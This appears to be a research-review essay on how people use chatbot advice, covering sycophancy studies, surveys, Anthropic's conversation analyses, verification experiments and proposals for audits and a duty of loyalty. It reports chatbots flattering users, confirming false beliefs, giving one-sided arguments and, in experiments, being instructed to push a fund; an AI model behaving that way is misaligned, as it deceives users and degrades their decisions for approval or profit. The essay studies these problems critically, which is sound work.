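A user who compares two chatbots on the first day will probably notice that one is slower and more demanding, but won't notice a difference in their own skill that takes weeks to develop. Users who become less able to judge news themselves also need the product more. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a provider has planned this, but a company that measured only return visits would count growing dependence as a success.

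### Planted errors and real ones

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Steven Shaw describes his experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. He also argues that experimenters should let people decide whether and how to consult a live chatbot, because showing them an answer marked as AI-generated isn't the same. His own experiments did this, but most of those by Marcoccia and colleagues used recorded answers. The film results were nevertheless similar whether people asked a live model, requested a recorded answer or saw one automatically.

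A bigger difference from everyday use is how often the chatbots were wrong. The puzzle chatbot was wrong about half the time because the researchers told it to be, and the film model was wrong almost every time because they had picked questions it couldn't answer. The model in the index-fund experiment was right 99% of the time when it wasn't told to promote a fund.

More accurate chatbots would mislead people less often overall, but people might follow a larger share of the wrong answers that remain. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time and its users, who have learned that checking is rarely worth the trouble, follow 95% of its wrong answers. They would accept about 2 wrong answers in every 100 consultations, compared with 40 in the puzzle experiment. This could still be serious if the 2 were about medicines or contracts. The planted mistakes were spread evenly across puzzles, but real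 ones are likely to be more common on obscure questions, where users have the least knowledge to check them against.

The stakes were also low. Nobody in these experiments risked their health or savings, and most could gain or lose only pennies on an answer. Payment made people more selective, which suggests they'd be more careful with a real medical or financial decision. But important decisions are often more complicated than a puzzle, and people may have to make them under stress, so they may miss a mistake even if they are more careful.

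When a chatbot isn't told to mislead, its advice can improve decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found small gains in accuracy even with a sycophantic chatbot, and there is similar evidence from people who invested their own money. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. After investors adopted the assistant, their holdings of index funds relative to individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return they lost through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, equivalent to $430 on a portfolio of $100,000. It fell by 1.01 points among the least diversified investors.

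Investors chose when to start using the assistant, so some of them may have been planning to diversify anyway. The advice to hold a broad mix of investments is also simple and widely accepted, and a chatbot is much more likely to get it right than to correctly judge whether a particular used car has rust in its frame. To find out how often chatbots mislead people in practice, researchers would have to grade the answers to people's real questions, taking account of the facts people left out, and then find out how those people used the answers.

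## Surveys and records of everyday use

In the experiments, researchers chose the questions. Pollsters ask people which decisions they take to chatbots in ordinary life, and providers can count how often each kind appears in users' messages. Researchers have a much harder time observing what people do after closing the chat, and few have followed the same person from question to outcome.

### Which decisions people bring to chatbots

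About half of American adults use chatbots. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put the share at 49% in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) and at 51% in a June survey of 3,488 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Both times, Pew asked users whether they "ever" used chatbots for particular purposes, so someone who once asked about a rash counts the same as someone who asks every day.

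| Purpose, in Pew's words | Month (2026) | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To get medical advice" | February | 42% | 20% |
| "For emotional support or advice" | February | 20% | 10% |
| "To figure out what's causing symptoms" | June | 50% | 25% |
| "To help decide whether to go to a doctor or other healthcare provider" | June | 29% | 15% |
| Any of eight health reasons | June | about 67% | 34% |

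The share of adults who consult chatbots about health was 20% or 34%, depending on the question. Overall use rose by only two points between the surveys, so growth explains little of the gap. People who had asked a chatbot to explain a lab result probably didn't think of this as "medical advice" until Pew listed it separately. When asked with a third wording in October 2025, 22% of adults said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*.

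Only one of the eight reasons, deciding whether to see a doctor, is a decision. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 47% of the people who use chatbots for health consider the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% consider it somewhat helpful. Pew didn't ask whether they had acted on it. High ratings are also weak evidence that the information improved their choices, since people in the British trial of medical scenarios chose no better with a chatbot than without one.

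Figures about money are harder to interpret. MIT Sloan's headline, *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, is consistent with Pew's figures only if nearly every chatbot user asks about money or if "AI" includes more than chatbots. (In February, 60% of adults told Pew that they read AI summaries on search pages.) Taha Choukhmane of MIT Sloan found that following AI financial advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to what standard economic models recommend, although the advice adjusted poorly after a change in income. His result does not show how many people follow the advice.

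### Counting requests for advice

Records of conversations don't depend on people's memory, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a request for advice. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers working with OpenAI had a language model classify a random sample of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. About 49% of the messages were "Asking", 40% were "Doing", such as drafting a document, and 11% were "Expressing", such as sharing a feeling.

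*Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes a definition of "Asking" in which the user wants information or clarification "to inform a decision". The category is much broader than that wording suggests, so the half of all messages that fall into it do not all concern decisions. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises it as seeking advice or information. A question about what a catalytic converter does would probably count, as would one about whether to sell a car.

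Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much narrower definition and got a much lower figure. It started with a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example with a question beginning "Should I…?" Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

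Anthropic's 6% can be consistent with Pew's much higher figures for people who "ever" ask for guidance, because a small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. If every conversation had an independent 6% chance of being a request for guidance, someone who had ten conversations a month would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of asking at least once that month. The real share must be lower, because some people ask often and others never do.

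Anthropic also had a model check the answers for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged and gave praise only where the idea deserved it. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations seeking guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations make up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users objected to Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user objected and 9% where the user didn't.

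Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship problems for training newer models. It then tested the models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, and the grader was another version of Claude, which may miss the kinds of flattery that Claude tends to produce. Still, Anthropic found the problem by examining answers directly, whereas OpenAI had waited for customers to complain in April 2025.

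In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, for example from family or a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

### Conversations that could weaken users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for more serious problems. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic. The team considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe.

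| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or gives fabricated information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to it |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

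A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. On conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of mild or severe would count as agreement for a conversation that people rated moderate.

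Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, this rate would mean 76,000 severe cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A chatbot's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much of its use is for software development.

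Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude agreed with what the user already thought. The next most common reason was that Claude gave falsely precise answers about things nobody could know. It rarely made things up outright. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, which Claude could judge only from the user's account. Nearly all users whose value judgements were at risk had asked for a verdict. When actions were at risk, Claude had often written complete messages for users to send to partners, relatives or employers.

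These ratings don't measure over-reliance. Someone who hands a significant decision to Claude and gets excellent advice still counts as a moderate case. Sharma and colleagues compare such reliance to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which can be harmful but usually isn't.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then returned to say they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could detect these cases only if the user gave some sign of them in the same conversation.

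### What users' ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations in general. The pattern was the same across subjects, so higher ratings for conversations about people's personal lives don't fully explain it.

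Among the conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users had adopted a false belief also received above-average ratings. Those in which users had acted or judged against their own values were rated well below average, often because the users had come to regret what they did. Users therefore give lower ratings when they recognise a mistake, and may reward the chatbot when they don't.

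OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up votes before its April 2025 update. A model trained on such votes would learn to avoid drafting messages that quickly backfire, but it would also learn to confirm false beliefs, because people who hold those beliefs are pleased to have them confirmed.

The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which supplies the reward signal by predicting which response people would prefer. The one they tested had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, so it did not depend on raw user approval.

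The researchers generated 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then picked the response that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these responses. The share of picked responses that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the sets grew, which suggests that the preference model did not consistently score such responses higher or lower than others. It did not reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but training with it would not remove the behaviour either.

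Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or fewer people may have rated answers to technical questions as those answers improved.

### What people did with personal advice

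*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests with it. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered questions about what they had done since the conversation.

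Some 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said that they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. The first figure doesn't measure reliance, because some people may have followed advice to do what they already intended, and the trial had no comparison group that had the same problems but no chatbot.

People may also misremember what they did, or give the answer they think researchers want. Maier and colleagues recorded donations instead of asking about them, and found that a chatbot's advice had no detectable effect.

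Luettgau and colleagues had a model rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% followed it even at the upper end. This suggests that people don't become much more cautious when a mistake would matter more. The trial did not test whether the advice was correct, so it doesn't show that they were wrong to follow it. The researchers screened every message for harm and replaced those that failed. On later review, 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and without the screening 22 participants would have seen at least one.

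Participants in the trial were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Cheng and Reshidi's model assumes that users check surprising answers more closely, which makes sycophancy profitable for the provider. The trial doesn't support that assumption, but it doesn't refute it either, because participants may have checked the surprising advice before following it.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so the advice on personal problems was probably not the reason. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated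 to change their lives.

The trial found no lasting benefit to well-being compared with talking to the same chatbot about something else. But well-being after three weeks is an imperfect measure of how good a decision was, because someone who sensibly leaves a bad job may feel worse for months.

### Memory and repeated use

In the same trial, giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Consumer chatbots increasingly have such details because they can store information from earlier conversations. These details may make the advice suit users better, but they can also make the chatbot more likely to agree with them.

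*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Penn State University, compared models' answers with and without context from 38 people's real conversations over two weeks. It distinguished agreement sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation, from perspective sycophancy, which is reflecting the user's viewpoint. Agreement sycophancy tended to increase when the model had context, and increased most when it had a memory profile, a stored description of the user. Models reflected the user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it correctly.

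The study had 38 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But it used real context, whereas most tests of sycophancy give the model a single message from a user with no chat history. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models may therefore understate how one-sided chatbots are with regular users.

It is also unclear whether models become more agreeable because of the specific information they have about the user or because any personal material makes a conversation feel more social. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment to test this, in which models answer invented users after receiving either the user's own profile or someone else's. If the wrong profile increases agreement just as much, the specific information about the user can't be the cause. A provider could then reduce sycophancy without giving up memory, for instance by supplying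 only the facts that a question requires.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a description of the user from a survey, and a third's had no information about the user. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and much less with personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. If regular users rate a chatbot more highly over time, its provider therefore can't assume that the advice has improved or that the chatbot's memory is responsible.

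### How users notice sycophancy

Some users detect sycophancy and try to correct for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) is based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, then read a selection closely.

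The most obvious sign was effusive praise at the start of an answer. Other users ran tests much like those researchers use. One, who was relying on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and the chatbot endorsed them all. Others asked the same question with a different slant, pretended to be another person or compared the answer with one from Claude or Gemini. Users can change the slant of a question without knowing anything about the subject, whereas they need to be able to recognise a bad idea to test a chatbot with one.

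About 8% of the discussions mentioned custom instructions or prompts against sycophancy. One user recommended asking about the advantages and disadvantages of a food instead of mentioning a suspected allergy, so that the question wouldn't reveal the expected answer. That removes the slant but also withholds the suspected allergy, which matters for the advice. Another user had learned to skip the compliments. This saves time but doesn't address one-sided arguments, which seemed to matter more than flattery in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

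Some people switched to a competitor, which is how market discipline is supposed to work. Others liked being agreed with, particularly when they were lonely or in distress, and some said it had helped them through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions and serious concern in about 9%. They estimated these shares by counting words and had searched for people already discussing the subject, so the figures can't show how many ordinary users notice sycophancy. Many of the forum's users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep them subscribing. That is evidence of distrust, but the users had no access to the company's decisions.

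### What providers could find out

Providers have the conversations, ratings and subscription records, and they decide which analyses to publish. Outside researchers have to recruit volunteers, as Jain and colleagues did, or read what people choose to post. Anthropic's findings may not apply to other chatbots, which have different users and behave differently. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that other companies could repeat the analysis on their own data.

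Even Anthropic's researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately to protect privacy. They would have missed someone who came back a month later in a new chat to report that the advice had failed. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance, which would provide some of the missing data on outcomes.

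Neither of Anthropic's analyses compares the answers people received with whether they kept their subscriptions. A provider could group subscribers by how sycophantic their guidance was and see who cancelled over the following year. People who seek reassurance may differ from other subscribers in many ways, so a randomised comparison of two versions of the chatbot would be more convincing. Either study would give more direct evidence than thumbs-up ratings on whether flattering advice earns a company money.

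## Deciding when to follow, check or disregard an answer

Until providers publish data on how their advice turns out, each user has to decide alone whether to follow an answer, check it first or disregard it. A simple rule helps, but users often have to guess the numbers it requires.

### A rule for following and checking

A user who cannot check an answer should follow it if the chatbot is right more often than they are on that kind of question, and otherwise disregard it. The kind of question matters because a chatbot that explains a repair bill correctly may have no information about rust in a particular frame. Disregarding an answer can also mean leaving the question open. Participants in a study by Marcoccia and colleagues almost stopped doing this once they could ask an AI.

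People can learn how accurate a chatbot is if they find out the right answers. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got this feedback adjusted their reliance to the chatbot's accuracy within a few rounds. But the paper warns that such feedback may be rare in real life and often comes late for financial, dietary or career advice. As a partial substitute, people can ask the chatbot several questions from the same area whose answers they already know, though familiar questions are probably easier for it than obscure ones.

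When a check is possible, it is worth making if

chance of error × loss from an error × chance the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose the chatbot is wrong about old cars 10% of the time, and a mechanic who charges $50 for an inspection would catch 80% of its mistakes. If a mistake would cost the car owner $5,000, the inspection saves 0.10 × $5,000 × 0.80 = $400 on average, so it is worth paying for. If a mistake would cost $200, the inspection saves only $16. It breaks even when a mistake would cost $625.

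A check can also do harm by leading someone to reject a correct answer. If the mechanic wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations, and each wrong rejection costs as much as following a wrong recommendation, the average saving on the $5,000 decision falls by 0.90 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $225, to $175. The inspection is still worth its price, but the break-even loss rises to about $1,430.

Users can compare an answer with their own opinion to help decide whether to check it. Suppose a car owner choosing between two options picks the better one 70% of the time, the chatbot picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 63% of the time and both are wrong 3% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is wrong in 3 ÷ 66, or 4.5%, of cases. When they disagree, the chatbot is wrong in 7 ÷ 34, or 21%, of cases. Ignoring false alarms, the inspection pays for itself if a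 wrong answer would cost more than about $300 when they disagree, or more than $1,375 when they agree.

Each user therefore has good reason to check surprising answers more closely. But in Cheng and Reshidi's model, this habit lets a company profit from sycophancy, and a sycophantic chatbot's mistakes are not independent of the user's.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose someone is 60% sure of an opinion and an adviser agrees with it. How much surer they should become depends on how often the adviser would have agreed anyway:

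confidence after agreement = 0.6 × A ÷ (0.6 × A + 0.4 × B)

Here A is the chance that the adviser agrees if the person is right, and B is the chance that it agrees if the person is wrong. An honest adviser with an A of 90% and a B of 10% raises confidence to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or 93%. A sycophantic adviser with an A of 95% and a B of 60% raises it only to 0.57 ÷ 0.81, or 70%. If the adviser disagrees, the same formula applies with 1 − A and 1 − B in place of A and B.

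| Adviser | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement | Share of the person's mistakes it contradicts | Loss above which the $50 inspection pays after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93% | 14% | 90% | $906 |
| Sycophantic | 70% | 16% | 40% | $211 |

An objection from the sycophantic adviser is almost as informative as one from the honest adviser, because both rarely contradict someone who is right. But the sycophantic adviser doesn't point out most mistakes. It is still worth consulting in this example, because someone who always followed it would be right 73% of the time instead of 60%. Always following the honest adviser would raise that to 90%.

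Mistaking a sycophantic adviser for an honest one can be expensive. If a wrong decision would cost $600, someone who believes the adviser is honest will skip an inspection after the adviser agrees with them, because they expect the inspection to save only $33. If the adviser is sycophantic, the inspection would have saved $142.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that their baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. When such a chatbot mentions a supporting argument, this is therefore weak evidence that the argument is important, while an opposing argument deserves more attention. Participants don't seem to have given opposing arguments more attention, since these were no more strongly associated with changes in their choices than supporting ones, although this is only a correlation.

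### Keeping one's leaning out of the question

A chatbot is less able to flatter an opinion the user hasn't revealed. Noshin and colleagues found ChatGPT users recommending neutral questions to one another for this reason, and two tests of models support the advice.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and had a model rewrite each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe…"), a conviction ("I am convinced…") and other variants. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and the last two also graded the replies for sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher, and scores rose with the certainty the prompt expressed.

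The researchers then had a model turn statements into questions before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. Some of the benefit may come from how the replies were graded, because a reply to a neutral question has no stated opinion to agree with. The questions also had no clear answers, so the test couldn't measure whether the advice became more accurate.

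Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, avoided the grading problem by asking yes-or-no questions. He gave 106 models 20 decisions, ranging from naming a cat to choosing between job offers, and asked about both options in each. When he asked only whether an option was the better choice, the models answered yes 48% of the time on average. When he added that the user had "settled on" the option, the average rose by 24 points to 72%, and the rate rose in 105 of the 106 models. Only one of two options can be better, but at a 72% yes rate the models would endorse both at least 44% of the time.

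Models said yes 41% of the time when the user stated a preference and added "right?", and 68% when the user added "maybe?". Newer models in most families resisted "right?" more than older ones, but even the most resistant models agreed with users who said they had settled on an option. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy towards confident users, whereas Parikh found more agreement with tentative ones. The results may differ because a model can read "maybe?" as asking only whether an option might be better. In both tests, the safest wording was a question that revealed no preference.

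Parikh's decisions had no correct answers either, so his figures can't give values for A and B in the formula. A "yes" to someone who has already settled on a cat's name may also be ordinary politeness. But the car owner can turn off the chatbot's memory and ask about his own decision in two separate chats, saying he leans one way in the first and the other way in the second. If it agrees both times, its agreement isn't evidence for either choice.

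### Asking a second source

A second chatbot is the quickest source to check an answer against, but it may repeat the first one's mistake. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

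Chatbots also tend to share errors when they make forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2 × correlation) ÷ 3), which reduces it by 8% at a correlation of 0.77 and by 32% at 0.2. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to share errors.

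A second chatbot can still be worth asking, even if it catches only half of the first one's mistakes, because asking takes only a minute. If the two disagree, it is a good time for the car owner to pay the mechanic. Agreement between them should reassure him much less than agreement between two people who had inspected the car separately.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied what people do when several sources are available. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared with each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, open a Google search with one click or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

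Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 never visited any. Participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots less checked more, and participants were somewhat more likely to search if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. The same suspicion led them to reject correct answers as well as incorrect ones. They seem to have checked largely out of habit, whereas under the rule they would check where mistakes are likely or serious.

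People who consulted more AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. This doesn't prove that AI is the better check, because everyone could use both and the people who chose AI may have differed in other ways. Yazan and colleagues had also picked the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, which made a web search an unusually poor way to catch them. Everyone could search, so the experiment can't show how much searching helped.

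Half of the participants got the chatbot's answers in a warm style, with emojis and emotional language. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other participants did, but the effect on their accuracy was not statistically significant.

### Interfaces that show where to check

Chatbots could help by marking the answers that most need checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). Participants choosing delivery vehicles had to find which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length, a question with a definite answer.

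The first experiment compared an ordinary search engine with a search tool based on GPT-3.5. Among its 90 participants, those using the search engine took an average of 3.4 minutes per decision, compared with 1.6 minutes for those using the AI tool. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four pairs of vehicles. On the fifth pair, the model often gave the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, and 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

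Some users of the AI tool avoided the mistake without consulting any other source. Of the 30 people who sent it a single query about the fifth pair, 23 got a wrong answer and followed it. The 11 who sent at least four queries all got accurate information and chose correctly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also suggests that splitting up a task helps. People who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who worked on parts of the task without seeing the model's answers showed no comparable sign of over-reliance.

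In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, and another saw a measurement in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the other measurements in green. On the pair where the model tended to err, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours. The highlighting helped mainly because it led people to ask again.

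The researchers had made the model's errors coincide with low confidence by giving it the correct measurements for everything except the first query about that pair. In ordinary use, a confident mistake would not be marked in red and might appear in green. Highlighting may also have a commercial drawback, since satisfaction averaged 4.2 out of 5 with plain text, 3.9 with red highlighting and 3.7 with both colours. These differences were not statistically significant among 120 people, but if they are real, a provider would easily detect them in an A/B test on millions of users.

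Richer displays can also make people trust an AI more without helping them tell its correct advice from its wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. With a richer interface, people followed 77.4% of its correct advice instead of 67.8%, but rejected 35.4% of its wrong advice instead of 43.8%. Because most of the advice was correct, their overall rate of appropriate reliance (following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice) rose from about 62% to 67%. If people followed and rejected advice at the same rates, the richer interface would lower appropriate reliance once the AI was wrong more than about 53% of the time.

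A general warning achieves little. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question, and it gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the answer, some had to click it before continuing, and the rest had none of these. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of those given the option to check did so. The icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust in the chatbot, which fell only among people who clicked a button.

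Those who chose to click may already have been more sceptical. The experiment also measured how credible people found the information, not what they decided. Every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, but a useful tool must also leave people willing to follow correct answers.

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that prompts to verify answers didn't make people more likely to check them, and that credible-looking sources made people less likely to. Checking less is reasonable if the sources support the answer, but a chatbot can cite a respectable source for a claim the source doesn't make.

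### When accurate advice stops a useful search

Advice can make decisions worse even if it is always true and the user reasons perfectly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves this with the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 10% chance of being severely ill, in which case treatment is worth 3, and a 30% chance of being mildly ill, in which case it is worth 1. In the remaining 60% of cases, treatment does harm and is worth −3. Withholding treatment is always worth 0.

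The doctor can run tests before deciding, and more informative tests cost more. Without AI, she does some testing. Now suppose an AI always tells her correctly whether the patient is severely ill. If the answer is yes, she treats. If it is no, the chance of mild illness is one-third and the chance that treatment would do harm is two-thirds, so treating without testing would be worth ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 3 = −1.67 on average. Tests could identify the mildly ill patients, but they would cost more than they are worth, so she stops testing and treats none of these patients.

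| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of the doctor's tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The quality of the decision falls by 17.6%. Before the advice, a test could reveal either a severe or a mild illness, and the two possibilities together justify its cost. The AI then does the more valuable part of the search, and the rest is not worth the cost of the test.

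The doctor saves more on tests than the decision loses in value, so she isn't making a mistake. But the patient bears the loss and gets none of the saving. The result is most worrying when one person does the checking and another lives with the decision. A car owner who pays for his own inspection may be right to accept a slightly worse decision in return for less effort. However, Chen and colleagues also give an example, with a different cost of information, in which advice leaves the decision-maker worse off even after counting the savings.

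They prove that true advice can't make decisions worse in this way if there are only two possible states, such as a sound frame and a rusty one. With three or more, improving the advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better, because people may stop searching before the advice is good enough to replace what they would have found. The theory shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is. It suggests asking which possibilities an answer leaves open and whether they call for different decisions.

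### Putting the burden on providers

Users need an error rate to apply the rule, and they need A and B to judge agreement. They can't estimate these well from a few conversations, but an independent auditor could measure them once for everyone. The auditor would put questions with known answers to the same chatbot that customers use, asking each question neutrally, then with a correct opinion attached, then with a mistaken one. With 400 questions, the estimate of B would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

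Average accuracy would not be enough to evaluate a source, because it can rise even as the source gives fewer useful warnings, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. Chen and colleagues also recommend that evaluators record whether advice leads people to do fewer follow-up tests, verify less and search less, since this effect cannot be measured by testing the answers alone.

American state attorneys general have asked companies to publish their own sycophancy tests. Independent audits would prevent a company from choosing questions that suit it, but providers can train models to pass if the wording is predictable. Parikh warns that a model could pass a test based on "right?" and still give way to a tentative user, so he recommends new wording for each release. Audits also need to use incomplete questions like those real people ask, since models in the British medical trial did far better with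 full case descriptions than with actual users. Frequent model updates can make audit results obsolete within weeks, and questions such as whether to leave a partner have no answer key.

A duty of loyalty would go further and require providers to put users' interests before their own when the two conflict, as lawyers must do for clients. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that collect personal data, which he calls information fiduciaries. For a chatbot, the duty could rule out recommendations that depend on a commission. It could also stop a provider from releasing a version that keeps more subscribers but gives worse advice in the provider's own tests. The duty wouldn't depend on users noticing a conflict of interest and correcting for it, as a notice about the conflict does. Such a notice made no measurable difference to investors in the index-fund experiment.

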